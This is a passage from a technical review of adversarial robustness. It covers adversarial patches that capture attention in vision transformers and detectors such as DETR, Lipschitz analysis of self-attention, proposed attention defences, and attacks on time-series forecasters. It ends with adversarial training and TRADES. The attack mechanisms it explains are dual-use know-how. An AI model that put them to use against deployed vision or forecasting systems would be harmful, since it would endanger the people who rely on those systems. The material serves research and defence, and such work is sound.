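The patch reduces most of the transformers to almost zero accuracy, while ResNet50 still classifies 49% of images correctly. However, PGD with momentum does most of this damage even without the attention term. Adding the term makes the largest difference for ViT-B with 384-pixel images and almost none for DeiT-B at that resolution. Training also matters, since DeiT-B still classifies 13.1% of images correctly and ViT-B only 0.1%, although they have the same architecture. The two least accurate models, ViT-T and DeiT-T, are among the most fragile, which doesn't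 fit the ranking claim.

The gap with ResNet50 depends partly on where the patch is. Moving the patch to the centre of the image reduced ResNet50's accuracy to 31.1% but changed the transformers' results little. With the patch there, DeiT-B with 384-pixel images kept an accuracy of at least 42.3% under every attack tried, more than ResNet50, although the patch covers only 0.17% of the larger image.

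Lovisotto and colleagues simulated an attention layer with random tokens and let an attacker alter one of them to find out when it could draw nearly all the attention. The attack succeeded if at least 95% of the queries gave that token at least 99% of their attention weight. The attack needed a smaller change when the learned matrices had larger entries, when the vectors were longer, and when the average token was further from zero. In the last case, the queries form one cluster and the keys another, so moving a key towards the queries raises its score for all of them. If queries and keys were mixed together, moving a key closer to some queries would take it further from others.

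The simulation gives the query and key matrices opposite signs, which makes the clusters separate. It therefore shows that one token can capture the output, but not how often this is possible in real networks. Trained networks do have matrices that can stretch vectors a lot. In the first layer of DeiT-B, the largest singular value of the combined query and key matrices, which measures this stretch, rose from 0.8 before training to 175 after.

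The best evidence that attention capture itself causes the errors comes from DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a CNN into a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues measured its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding and labelling objects, on 100 COCO images. A 64-by-64-pixel patch reduced one version's score from 54.4 to 31.8 with an ordinary attack, and to 2.1 with the attention term. An attack that ignored the detector's output, and only raised the scores of one token out of at least 625 tokens in the first attention layer, also reduced it to 2.1. The researchers left out detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the patch must have suppressed the detection of objects elsewhere in the image.

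The other three versions of DETR kept scores between 4.2 and 21.0 under the combined attack. The paper's abstract mentions patches of 0.5% of the image and a score below 3, but the score fell below 3 only with the largest patch, which covers up to 0.64% of the image. With a patch of less than 0.49%, the lowest score was 3.3.

### Ignoring damage and following an attacker

Attention can also protect a network from bad input. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared two pairs of networks of similar size and accuracy, which they trained with the same settings. They either damaged some of the 196 image patches with natural corruptions or let an attacker rewrite a few patches completely. The fooling rate is the share of images that a network then got wrong, out of those that both networks had classified correctly:

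| Model | 96 corrupted patches | 196 corrupted patches | 1 adversarial patch | 2 adversarial patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 18.2% | 49.8% | 30.6% | 59.3% |
| DeiT-small | 7.4% | 38.9% | 61.5% | 95.4% |
| ResNet18 | 31.6% | 61.3% | 39.4% | 73.8% |
| DeiT-tiny | 14.6% | 55.9% | 63.3% | 95.8% |

The transformers are more robust than CNNs to corrupted patches but less robust to adversarial ones. This may be because attention weights depend on the input, whereas a CNN applies the same weights whatever a patch contains. A corrupted patch usually matches the queries less well, so it receives less weight, but an attacker can search for the content that matches them best and so receives more.

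The softmax example also shows why the protection appears only when many patches are corrupted. With equal scores, one corrupted token has 0.5% of the weight, so ignoring it makes little difference. But 96 corrupted tokens together have 49%, and lowering each of their scores by 5 reduces this to 0.6%. An attacker, by contrast, needs only one token to gain a large share of the weight. This is consistent with Gu and colleagues' finding that four corrupted patches hardly affected either architecture, while four adversarial patches misled DeiT-small on every image.

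They also tested other architectures to see whether attention was responsible. MLP-Mixer divides images into patches as a ViT does but has no attention, and a single adversarial patch misled it on 31.4% of images, about as often as ResNet50. Swin transformers, which have small attention windows, were about as robust as the CNNs. These results are good evidence that the division into patches isn't what makes ViTs vulnerable, though the networks differ in other ways too. Swin did poorly, however, when Shao and colleagues attacked whole images.

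Gradient measurements suggest that an adversarial patch often captures only part of the model's attention. The input value with the steepest gradient lay inside the patch in only 8.3% of cases for DeiT-small, though this was still more than the 0.17% for ResNet50. Gu and colleagues also observed that most of DeiT's attention stayed on the object. Their mathematical explanation, which assumes that the patch's attention weight is close to 1, therefore describes an extreme case.

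The attack also works best when the patch lines up with a token. When the attacker placed the patch at random, so that it could cover parts of several tokens, the fooling rate for DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, still well above ResNet50's rate. An attacker who sticks a printed patch on a real object would have little control over this alignment.

The comparison does not hold for every kind of patch and training recipe. Bai and colleagues found that a CNN could be as robust as a transformer to small visible patches. *Patch-Fool* (2022) found ViTs more vulnerable than CNNs to its own patch attack, but results from weaker and sparser variants of the attack suggest that the ranking depends on how many pixels the attacker changes in each patch and by how much. When Gu and colleagues limited the change within one patch to roughly the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget, the fooling rates fell to 11.2%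 for DeiT-tiny and 2.9% for ResNet18.

### Smoothness and the Lipschitz constant

A more general argument concerns how quickly a network's output can change. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

for every pair of inputs. It is 2 for $f(x) = 2x$, while $f(x) = x^2$ has none because its slope grows without limit. A known constant gives protection against every attack within some distance. If the right class leads by 3 points and the constant of this lead is 10, no change shorter than 0.3 can reverse the prediction.

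CNNs with the usual activation functions have a finite Lipschitz constant, since each layer applies fixed weights and a function of limited slope. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has none. Take three tokens that are single numbers, 0, $R$ and $-R$, and let every learned matrix equal 1. The first token's scores are all zero, so its output is the average of the three tokens. If that token moves slightly away from zero, its output changes at a rate of $(2R^2 + 1)/3$. This rate is 1 when $R = 1$ and 67 when $R = 10$, so with $R = 10$ a shift of 0.01 moves the output by about 0.67. The rate has no upper limit because $R$ can be arbitrarily large.

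The attacker in this example alters the token that supplies the query, whereas a patch attack mainly works by altering a key, so the theorem concerns a different way of exploiting the softmax. The theorem also requires inputs of unlimited size. Pixel values are limited, and Kim and colleagues point out that attention has a finite constant on any bounded range of inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that restricting the analysis to bounded inputs is not a significant limitation in practice.

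Normalisation layers also limit the length of each token's vector inside the network by rescaling it, so even an extreme patch cannot give an attention layer an arbitrarily long vector. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) note in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that the maximum length then depends only on the network's learned parameters. The slopes can therefore no longer be infinite, as they are in the theorem, but the bound on them may still be large.

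For token vectors of bounded length, Castin and colleagues proved that attention's Lipschitz constant grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. It can grow this fast when a fixed share of the tokens put nearly all their weight on the same token, which is what a patch attacker tries to achieve. Suppose all 197 tokens copy the value of one token. If that value moves by $\delta$, all 197 outputs move by $\delta$, and the $\ell_2$ length of the total change is $\sqrt{197}\,\delta$, or about $14\delta$. If the weights were equal and stayed fixed, each output would move by only $\delta/197$, for a total of about $0.07\delta$.

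These totals cover all the outputs together. In the first case, the class token's output still moves by only $\delta$ in this layer, so the prediction is not necessarily 14 times as sensitive.

In practice, the growth was usually slower. Castin and colleagues measured the constant around real texts of up to 100 tokens in single attention layers of the language models BERT and GPT-2. It grew roughly with $n^{1/4}$, so quadrupling the length raised it by about 41% instead of doubling it. On inputs the researchers designed to be sensitive, it did grow with $\sqrt{n}$. In the pretrained GPT-2, growth on real text could be even faster, apparently because text length was correlated with token size after normalisation.

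These results don't show whether attention or convolution is more robust. A CNN's Lipschitz constant can also be very large, and the calculated upper bounds for CNNs are often much higher than the true values. The smoothness argument supports the view that attention can react sharply to a small change, but finding out whether this makes networks with attention more fragile than others requires attacking trained networks.

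### Modified attention layers

Several proposed repairs make it harder for one token to dominate. Gu and colleagues divide all the scores by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 before the softmax. With $T = 2$, a lead of 10 counts as 5, so the patch's share in the earlier example falls from 99% to 43%. An attacker who can raise the lead to 20 restores the share to 99%. In their experiments, the change made ViTs more robust to adversarial patches with little loss of clean accuracy, but it barely helped Swin. They tested it with their usual attack, which doesn't target the attention scores directly, so Attention-Fool might do more damage.

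Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with the squared distance between query and key, so that the score is highest when the two coincide:

$$s_{ij} = -\frac{\|q_i - k_j\|^2}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

They also use the same matrix for queries and keys, and prove that the resulting layer has a finite Lipschitz constant for inputs of any size. This design would also limit capture, because each token's query is identical to its own key, so its score for itself is zero, the highest possible. Another token can at best equal that score, so it can never receive more than half the weight. Half may still be enough to mislead a network, especially over several layers.

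The researchers tested this layer on predicting text one character at a time, but did not test it under attack. With a fixed learning rate, the best models with ordinary and distance-based attention predicted about equally well. Ordinary transformers failed to train beyond 10 layers, while those with the new layer trained stably with up to 18. The proven bound still grows slightly faster than $\sqrt{n}$, so the new layer does not remove the dependence on length.

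*ProTransformer* (2024) changes the averaging step instead. A weighted average minimises the weighted sum of squared distances to the values, and the squaring makes distant values affect it strongly. The method replaces the average with an estimate that a single token can dominate less easily. A weighted median illustrates the idea. If one token has a value of 100 and 43% of the weight, and all the others have a value of 0, the average is 43 but the median is 0. If that token had 99% of the weight, the median would be 100, so this kind of repair works best if something else keeps the weights from becoming too unequal.

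Deformable attention restricts which tokens can affect one another. Each query draws on only a few sampled positions, so one token cannot dominate the attention of every query. Alam and Alouani (2023), in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, found that existing attacks on ordinary transformers did not transfer to deformable ones. They then designed an attack that works despite the restriction, using one patch to redirect the sampled positions to a second patch, which contains the misleading pattern.

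Detection transformers are also vulnerable to attacks that don't use a patch. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) describes an attack that disturbs attention with small changes within an $\ell_\infty$ budget. A defence that only detects dominant tokens or visible patches could miss it.

*PatchGuard* (2025), which uses a ViT to detect anomalies, argues that a network is easier to attack when its attention is sparse, meaning that the weights happen to concentrate on a few tokens. On medical scans, images with more widely spread attention were less vulnerable, but these were different images in the same network, so something else about them could explain the result. The argument does not contradict the robustness of Swin, whose attention is sparse in a different sense because its design prevents distant tokens from interacting. It is harder to reconcile with the paper's own comparison of sparse attention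 to CNNs with small receptive fields, since CNNs withstood adversarial patches better in experiments by Gu and colleagues.

Developers can also leave the layer unchanged and train it differently. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) corrects the attention of robot-control models during training, which adds no computation when the robot is running. According to the paper, defences that clean up the input need testing with adaptive attacks. The same applies to modified attention. In *MIMIR*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) pretrain transformers to reconstruct clean images from attacked ones with most patches hidden. They report that their models withstand adaptive attacks, but they designed the method against small changes across the image, not freely chosen patches.

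### Whether one token can capture a forecaster

No published study appears to show one token capturing a forecasting model's attention. The closest evidence comes from attacks on a few time steps. In *INTARG*, Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) multiplied a forecaster's error by up to 2.42 while attacking fewer than 10% of time steps, choosing those with high model confidence and large expected error. Su and colleagues describe an earlier attack that hides each time step in turn to measure its importance, then alters only the most important ones. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) also develops sparse attacks, including indirect ones, against models that forecast several related series.

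Such results show that a few readings can matter a great deal, but not that attention is the reason. Chao and colleagues found that concentrated attacks also worked against an LSTM and a CNN-LSTM, neither of which relies on dot-product attention.

Patel (2025), in *Transformers in Time-Series Forecasting*, tested an attention layer modified to vary which connections between tokens are active. On two datasets, the modified forecaster predicted about as well as a standard transformer on clean data and had lower errors under FGSM and BIM attacks. Both attacks rely on gradients, which varying the connections can make less reliable, so gradient masking could explain part of the improvement. The lower errors also don't show whether a single token had controlled the standard model's output.

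A forecasting model that divides 96 past values into segments of 16 has only six tokens. With equal scores, each gets 17% of the weight, and a score lead of 5 gives one of them 97%. But most forecasting studies allow the attacker only limited changes to each reading, whereas an image attacker can usually fill a patch with any pixel values. A sensor that fails completely would be closer to an adversarial patch, although a fault is unlikely to match the queries as well as a pattern that an attacker has optimised.

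An experimenter could test the mechanism by altering one token in a trained forecaster's input and running the model twice, first letting the attention weights change with the altered input, then fixing them at the weights computed from the clean input. If the error rose much more in the first run, the attack would be acting mainly by changing the weights. If the errors were similar, the altered values would be causing most of the error, as they could in a network without attention.

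## Input length, model size, normalisation and pretraining as causes

The most accurate attention-based forecasters usually also take longer inputs than older networks, have more parameters, rescale each input by its own mean and spread, and are pretrained on large collections of other series. LSTMs also have gates that limit how strongly an extreme input can affect them. Any of these differences could make an attention model look fragile, or an LSTM look stable, even if attention had no effect on robustness.

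### Input length

The linear model described earlier has 100 inputs with weights of 0.1, so an attacker who changes each input by 0.05 shifts the output by 0.5. With 400 inputs, the result depends on how large the weights are:

| Weight of each of the 400 inputs | Shift when each input changes by 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 0.025 | 0.5 |

A longer input gives the attacker more power unless the weights shrink in proportion to its length, as they do in a plain average.

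In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) showed that networks start out like the middle row. Developers give a new network random weights, usually with a typical size proportional to one over the square root of the number of inputs to a unit, so that signals neither fade nor explode from layer to layer. The attacker's effect then grows with the square root of the input size. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in direct proportion to input size because they did not account for weights getting smaller as the number of inputs increases.

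Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the square-root rule for untrained networks with fully connected or convolutional layers and ReLU activations, almost regardless of architecture. The proof applies to attacks small enough that the gradient of the loss predicts their effect. It does not cover networks that add a layer's input to its output, such as standard transformers.

To test whether the rule holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, then trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. The largest images have 64 times as many values as the originals but contain no more information. Clean accuracy was the same at every size, but the networks became more vulnerable as the images grew, roughly as the square-root rule predicts. The attack budget was 0.08% of the pixel range, or about a fifth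 of one step in an 8-bit image file.

A network could avoid this vulnerability by averaging the 64 copies of each pixel, which would give the attacker no more influence than on the small image. Ordinary training did not produce such a network, but training on PGD attacks came close. Strengthening this training weakened and eventually eliminated the effect of image size, and clean accuracy began to fall only when the effect was almost gone.

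Other theorists attribute the problem to the data. Gilmer et al. and Shafahi et al. found that robustness becomes harder to achieve in higher dimensions if the data are spread fairly evenly across them. Simon-Gabriel et al. object that photographs are not spread this way, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises. Higher resolution should therefore make robust classification easier. In support of this, networks trained with PGD achieved a much better combination of accuracy and robustness on photographs of 256 by 256 pixels than on shrunken copies.

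*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) separates two quantities that are easy to confuse. Earlier work varied the size of the input, whereas this paper keeps the input fixed and varies the number of dimensions in which the attacker may change it. The linear model shows why the difference matters in forecasting. If $n$ inputs each have a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the attacker can change $k$ of them by $\varepsilon$, the output shifts by

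$$\frac{\varepsilon k}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If a forecaster's input grows from 128 values to 512, an attacker who controls half of the values becomes twice as powerful. An attacker who controls 64 values at both lengths becomes half as powerful, because each value has less weight in the longer input.

When Zhang and colleagues made this change and let PGD alter half the values, the error of foundation models rose more than sevenfold. That is more than either the doubling from the formula or the fourfold increase that would occur if the weights did not shrink at all, so the number of alterable values is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

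The attack budget may be part of the cause, because it grows with the variance of the input, and a longer stretch of a drifting series usually has a larger variance. In a random walk, where each value equals the last one plus a random step, four times the length gives about four times the variance and so four times the budget. Together with the doubling from the formula, that would make the attacker eight times as powerful. A series with a steady daily cycle would show little of this effect, because 128 hourly values already cover five days.

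A controlled test would fix the permitted change in the original units and vary the input length and the number of alterable values separately. An experimenter could also adapt the image test by repeating each reading four times and retraining the forecaster, which would lengthen the input without adding information. Until someone runs such a test, input length remains a good candidate for a hidden cause of the apparent trade-off, because longer inputs also improved the forecasters' clean accuracy.

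### Model size

Larger versions of the same forecaster were usually more vulnerable to PGD. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more directions in the input space that an attacker can exploit. But a forecaster that reads 128 values has 128 input dimensions whatever its size. Extra parameters could still make its output change more steeply along some of them. The theory of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues predicts that size has no effect in an untrained network, so if the theory applies to these models, any effect of size must come from training.

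The evidence for an effect of size is weak. PGD works on only nine model versions, from four of the six families. In one family, TimesFM, the smaller version was more vulnerable. Another, TimeMoE, appears to mask its gradients, so its PGD results are unreliable. That leaves two versions of UniTS and three of Moirai. Chronos has the widest range of sizes, from 8 million to 710 million parameters, but PGD does not work on it, and size had no consistent effect under black-box attacks.

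There is little evidence from image classifiers that size causes fragility. In the comparisons described earlier, the larger networks in a family were often both more accurate and slightly harder to attack. Mądry and colleagues also found that extra capacity helps a network withstand strong attacks when it is trained on them.

The length of training may matter more than size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that training a network after its training loss had stopped falling could still improve its accuracy on test images, but severely damaged its robustness. The last few points of accuracy came with much steeper slopes. This trade-off occurs within one network of fixed architecture and size. It could also be mistaken for an effect of size, because a larger network often fits its training data sooner and so spends more of a fixed schedule training after its loss has stopped falling.

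To isolate the effect of model size, an experimenter would train several sizes of one architecture on the same data, each from several random starting points. Comparing the models after equal training and again at equal clean error would show whether size affects robustness other than by changing how closely a model fits the data. The comparison should use errors under attack and include a black-box attack in case unreliable gradients make PGD less effective.

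### Normalisation by the input's own mean and spread

Electricity use may double over the years, and two customers may differ a hundredfold. Reversible instance normalisation (RevIN) lets one network handle such differences. It first subtracts the mean $\mu_x$ of the past values from each value and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma_x$. The network $f$ forecasts on this common scale, and a final step restores the original one:

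$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x - \mu_x}{\sigma_x}, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma_x f(\tilde{x}) + \mu_x$$

The original method also has two learned constants, but *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) found that removing them made almost no difference to accuracy.

RevIN often appears in accurate models because it helps improve their accuracy. Ahmed, Krompaß and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study on How Data Normalization Affects Zero-Shot Generalization*, tested four foundation models on series they had not been trained on. RevIN reduced their error by 89% compared with raw values and by 44% compared with other normalisation methods. *NoRIN* (2026) calls RevIN a near-universal component of modern forecasters and names PatchTST, iTransformer and linear models among those that use it.

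The benefit of RevIN depends on the data. Berthelier and colleagues trained PatchTST to forecast a day ahead for electricity customers who were not in its training data. Its mean squared error was 23.6 when they normalised all the data with one mean and standard deviation, and 0.93 when they used RevIN. On road traffic, where the series were more alike, RevIN raised the error from 6.5 to 7.3.

RevIN could also create a weakness, because one false reading changes the scale of the whole forecast. Suppose the past 96 hourly readings have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and follow a daily cycle that swings 14 above and below the mean. A faulty sensor then replaces one reading with 583. The mean rises to about 105 and the standard deviation to about 50. On the normalised scale, the daily swing shrinks from 1.4 to 0.28.

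The forecast now depends on how the network responds to the smaller swing. If the network predicts the usual swing of 1.4, the last step multiplies it by 50, and the forecast swings 70 above and below its mean, five times the correct 14. If it instead predicts a swing of 0.28, matching its input, the same multiplication gives the correct swing of 14, and the only error is that the forecast is 5 too high.

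No published study appears to have attacked the same forecaster with and without RevIN, so this explanation is still a hypothesis. It is also more relevant to faults than to small attacks, because the false reading in the example lies 48 standard deviations above the mean and a simple check would catch it. With 336 past readings, a single spike would have to be about 90 standard deviations high to have the same effect.

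An attacker who can change each reading by at most $\varepsilon$ can change the mean and the standard deviation by at most $\varepsilon$ each. With the wind-power budget of 0.15 standard deviations, the standard deviation can grow by at most 15%. The largest budget of Zhang and colleagues can double the standard deviation of a series with a variance of 1, but PGD multiplied TimesFM's error by about 34 on average. UniTS, TimeMoE and Moirai also use RevIN, but PGD raised their errors far less. RevIN alone therefore cannot explain why TimesFM is so fragile.

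Naturally occurring outliers provide some evidence that RevIN can fail. In *Noise or Signal?*, Fu and Yang (2025) trained the linear forecaster DLinear without RevIN, with RevIN, and with a version of RevIN that uses the median and the median distance from it. On electricity data, the mean squared error over the next 96 steps was 13.3 without RevIN, 104.0 with it, and 12.9 with the median version. The mean absolute error only roughly doubled with RevIN, from 0.40 to 0.78, so a small number of very bad forecasts must account for most of the increase in squared error.

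The distorted mean or the forecaster's constant term is a more likely cause of these failures than an inflated swing. In a linear forecaster, dividing the input by the standard deviation and multiplying the output by it cancel out, except for their effect on the constant term. The result does not necessarily contradict the large benefit that Berthelier and colleagues found on electricity data, because they used a different network and tested it on new customers, whose unfamiliar scales are the problem that RevIN addresses.

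Using the median is not always an improvement. Fu and Yang point out that a spike may be a sign of a more volatile period. On data from an electricity transformer, RevIN had the lower squared error at three of four forecast lengths. The median also gives little protection against an attacker who shifts every reading by a small amount, because the median shifts too.

Spikes might also do damage through the embedding. Many foundation models use a continuous embedding, a learned function that turns input values into internal vectors and tends to keep distant values far apart. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) uses outliers as an example of how the embedding interacts with other design choices. A very large value could dominate the network's internal calculation even if the last step used the correct scale.

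An experiment could separate these routes by running a trained forecaster twice on the same spiked or attacked input. The first run would use that input's mean and standard deviation throughout. The second would replace them with the clean input's values only in the last step, which restores the scale. If the second forecast were much better, the restored scale would be causing most of the error. Training the same network with RevIN, with the median version and with one fixed scale, and then attacking each version with its method in mind, would show whether a different method helps against an attacker who adapts to it.

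### Saturating gates

An LSTM limits its own response to extreme inputs. It computes its hidden state $h$ from the memory cell $c$ and an output gate $o$:

$$h = o \cdot \tanh(c)$$

Each entry of the hidden state lies between −1 and 1, because the gate lies between 0 and 1 and tanh lies between −1 and 1. If the forecast is a weighted sum of 64 such entries with weights of 0.1, no input can move it more than 6.4 from its constant term. A GRU has a similar limit, but a linear forecaster has none, and a spike ten times as large shifts its forecast ten times as far.

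The results of TS-Fault fit this explanation. From the mildest to the harshest faults, the LSTM's error rose only from 0.77 to 0.79, while PatchTST's rose from 7.9 to 190. Zhao and colleagues attribute the LSTM's stability to smoothing by the recurrent hidden state. But smoothing alone would only reduce the damage from a fault, and the damage would still grow with the fault's size. A nearly flat error is more consistent with a limit, or with a network that makes little use of its recent input. PatchTST's use of RevIN may also contribute to the difference, because RevIN passes a false change in the input's mean straight to the forecast.

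A bounded output can still be very sensitive to small perturbations. Near zero, changing the input to tanh by 0.05 changes its output by almost as much. Small changes to many inputs can also add up before tanh limits them. If a unit adds 100 inputs with weights of 0.5, raising each input by 0.05 adds 2.5 to the total and moves the unit's output from 0 to 0.99. Mode and Hoque attacked LSTM and GRU forecasters as well as a CNN, and Su and colleagues, who study attacks on live series, describe those attacks as effective.

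Saturation can make an LSTM look more robust than it is. When a unit's total is 3, tanh is 0.995 and its slope is only about 0.01, so PGD has almost no gradient to guide its changes to the input. A larger coordinated change could still bring the total back towards zero, where the unit responds strongly. This is a form of gradient masking, and a black-box attack would help detect it.

The limit applies to real extremes as well as false ones, so an LSTM whose output is capped cannot forecast a record demand above the cap.

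An experimenter could test this easily by clipping a transformer's inputs to within, say, five standard deviations of the training mean, before any other normalisation. If the transformer's error then stopped growing as the faults became more severe, limiting extreme inputs would explain much of the LSTM's advantage. Clipping should make almost no difference to small attacks on ordinary readings, so if the LSTM remained more robust to those, that robustness would need another explanation.

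### Pretraining

A pretrained forecaster has learned from many series what usually comes next. If a few days of readings look like a daily cycle, it can continue the cycle without having trained on that series. Relying on learned patterns could also increase the error that false readings cause. If the false readings resemble the start of a trend common in the training data, the model may extend that trend far into the future, while a model that relies less on such patterns would change its forecast less.

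TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai may fail in TS-Fault because pretraining leads them to predict smooth, periodic series and they cannot adapt when a fault breaks those patterns. Zhao and colleagues, who propose this explanation, call it only "a plausible mechanism". The same faults raised the error of a method that just repeats the last reading by about four-fifths as much as they raised the three models' error. That method has no pretraining, so pretraining is not needed to explain much of the damage.

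In *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) tested which patterns two newer models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, tend to forecast, without using adversarial attacks. They generated series from simple formulas, gave each model 200 values and compared the pattern in the next 200 values it forecast with the pattern in the input. They changed one setting of a formula while keeping the random noise the same, so they could attribute any change in the forecast to that setting.

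Both models handled trends and regular waves well in some settings, but they failed suddenly on a series that switches between steady rises and steady falls at fixed intervals. That series contains very little noise, so a forecaster that recognised the rule could predict it well. TimesFM-2.5 also failed on a series that builds up to a threshold and then drops to zero. But in half of the settings for that series, the 200 input values end before the first drop, so no forecaster could have learned the threshold from them.

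Jander and colleagues also conclude that the models overestimate persistence, the tendency of a high value to follow another high value. The evidence for this is weaker, because a good forecast leaves out unpredictable noise and so should look smoother than the series. They suggest that the pretraining data might explain the failures, but their experiment changes the input series, not the pretraining data.

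Model design can produce similar behaviour. Yu and colleagues compare Chronos with its successor Chronos-Bolt, which has the same underlying transformer and is similar in size and pretraining data. Chronos-Bolt processes the input in larger segments, uses a continuous embedding and trains with a different loss. Its developers checked these changes on standard benchmarks, but the older Chronos forecasts chaotic systems more accurately. With segments of 16 values, Chronos-Bolt also captures slow patterns much better than fast ones. Because the two models have similar pretraining data, that data alone cannot explain how they behave on unusual series.

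Pretraining may even improve robustness. Zhang and colleagues attribute the robustness of UniTS to pretraining on several tasks at once, although they did not test a version without it. What a model is pretrained on could therefore matter more than whether it is pretrained at all.

To test whether learned expectations amplify errors, an experimenter could train one architecture in three ways: from scratch on the target series, by pretraining alone, and by pretraining followed by training on the target series. The experimenter would then test all three versions on faults of equal size, some that preserve the familiar cycle and some that break it. If learned expectations do amplify errors, the pretrained version should perform unusually badly only when the cycle breaks, and adding series with sudden breaks to its pretraining data should reduce the damage.

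## What training for robustness costs in accuracy

Most of the models described so far were trained only for accuracy on ordinary data. Training a model to withstand attacks as well usually makes it less accurate on that data. For image classifiers, this loss of accuracy has shrunk but not disappeared. For forecasters, the effect ranges from a large increase in error on ordinary data to an improvement.

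### Training on attacked inputs

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest clean error on the training data. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, minimises the robust error instead:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

For each batch of training inputs, the developer approximates the attacker's inner maximisation by running PGD against the current network. The developer then takes a step of the outer minimisation by adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the altered inputs. The next batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed. With ten PGD steps, each adjustment takes about eleven passes through the network instead of one. Adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training, according to Zhang and colleagues,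 who introduced the variant TRADES in 2019.

A linear classifier shows what this training changes. Suppose it answers with the sign of the score $w \cdot x$, and the right answer $y$ is +1 or −1. The worst attack within an $\ell_\infty$ budget reduces the margin $y\,w \cdot x$ to

$$y\,w \cdot x - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Adversarial training penalises every weight, so a feature is roughly worth using only if it favours the right answer by more than the attacker can shift it. In the problem that Tsipras and colleagues study, a weak feature favours the right answer by 0.03 on average and the attacker can shift it by 0.06, so adversarial training drops it.

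### The error split and TRADES

TRADES starts from the split of robust error introduced earlier, which is easy to derive. Take a classifier that answers with the sign of its score $f(x)$. It makes a robust error on an input if it answers wrongly anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of that input. There are two ways this can happen, and they never overlap. The classifier may already be wrong at $x$, which is a clean error. Or it may be right at $x$ but wrong at some nearby $x'$. In that case the score changes sign between the two points, so the decision boundary passes within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Zhang and colleagues call this the boundary error:

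$$\text{robust error} = \underbrace{\Pr[f(x)y \le 0]}_{\text{clean error}} + \underbrace{\Pr[f(x)y > 0 \text{ and } f(x)f(x') \le 0 \text{ for some } x']}_{\text{boundary error}}$$

A developer cannot minimise these probabilities directly by following gradients, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the number of mistakes the same. TRADES therefore replaces each count with a smooth loss that is at least 1 whenever the corresponding mistake occurs. With several classes, the objective becomes

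$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x'))\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers, and the second penalises any difference between the network's outputs for the original and altered inputs, whether or not either is correct. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between them, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training. A very large $\beta$ favours a network that gives the same answer to every input, which no attack can change. The gradient of the second term is zero at the unaltered input, as it is in attacks that use a forecaster's own clean forecast as the reference, so the search for the altered input starts from a random point nearby.

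The table shows results, in per cent, for a ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with different weights. The attack was 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The two error columns follow from the accuracies.

| Weight $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 | 8.7 | 64.8 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 | 13.0 | 42.3 |
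| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 | 14.8 | 37.0 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 | 18.3 | 31.1 |

As the weight rises, each further point of robust accuracy requires giving up more clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and loses 4 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6 and loses 5. The first increase improves average accuracy if attackers alter more than about 19% of inputs, but the second does so only if they alter more than about 47%.

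The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the task. On handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 4.6 points and reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. The researchers suggest that this is because the digits are easier to classify.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

A better training method can improve both clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 47.0% robust accuracy under PGD. With a weight of 1, TRADES reached 88.6% and 49.1% using the same architecture, a wide residual network with 34 layers. With a weight of 6, it reached 84.9% and 56.6%. Ordinary training of that architecture gave 95.3% clean accuracy, so training for robustness still lowered clean accuracy by about 7 to 10 points.

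Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen considerably since then. RobustBench measures it with AutoAttack, which is stricter than PGD. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, an independent list of RobustBench results, gives 66.1% for a method from 2021 and 70.7% and 71.1% for two from 2023. All three use a 70-layer wide residual network, so network size explains little of the gain. The list omits clean accuracy, so it does not show whether the loss in clean accuracy has also shrunk.

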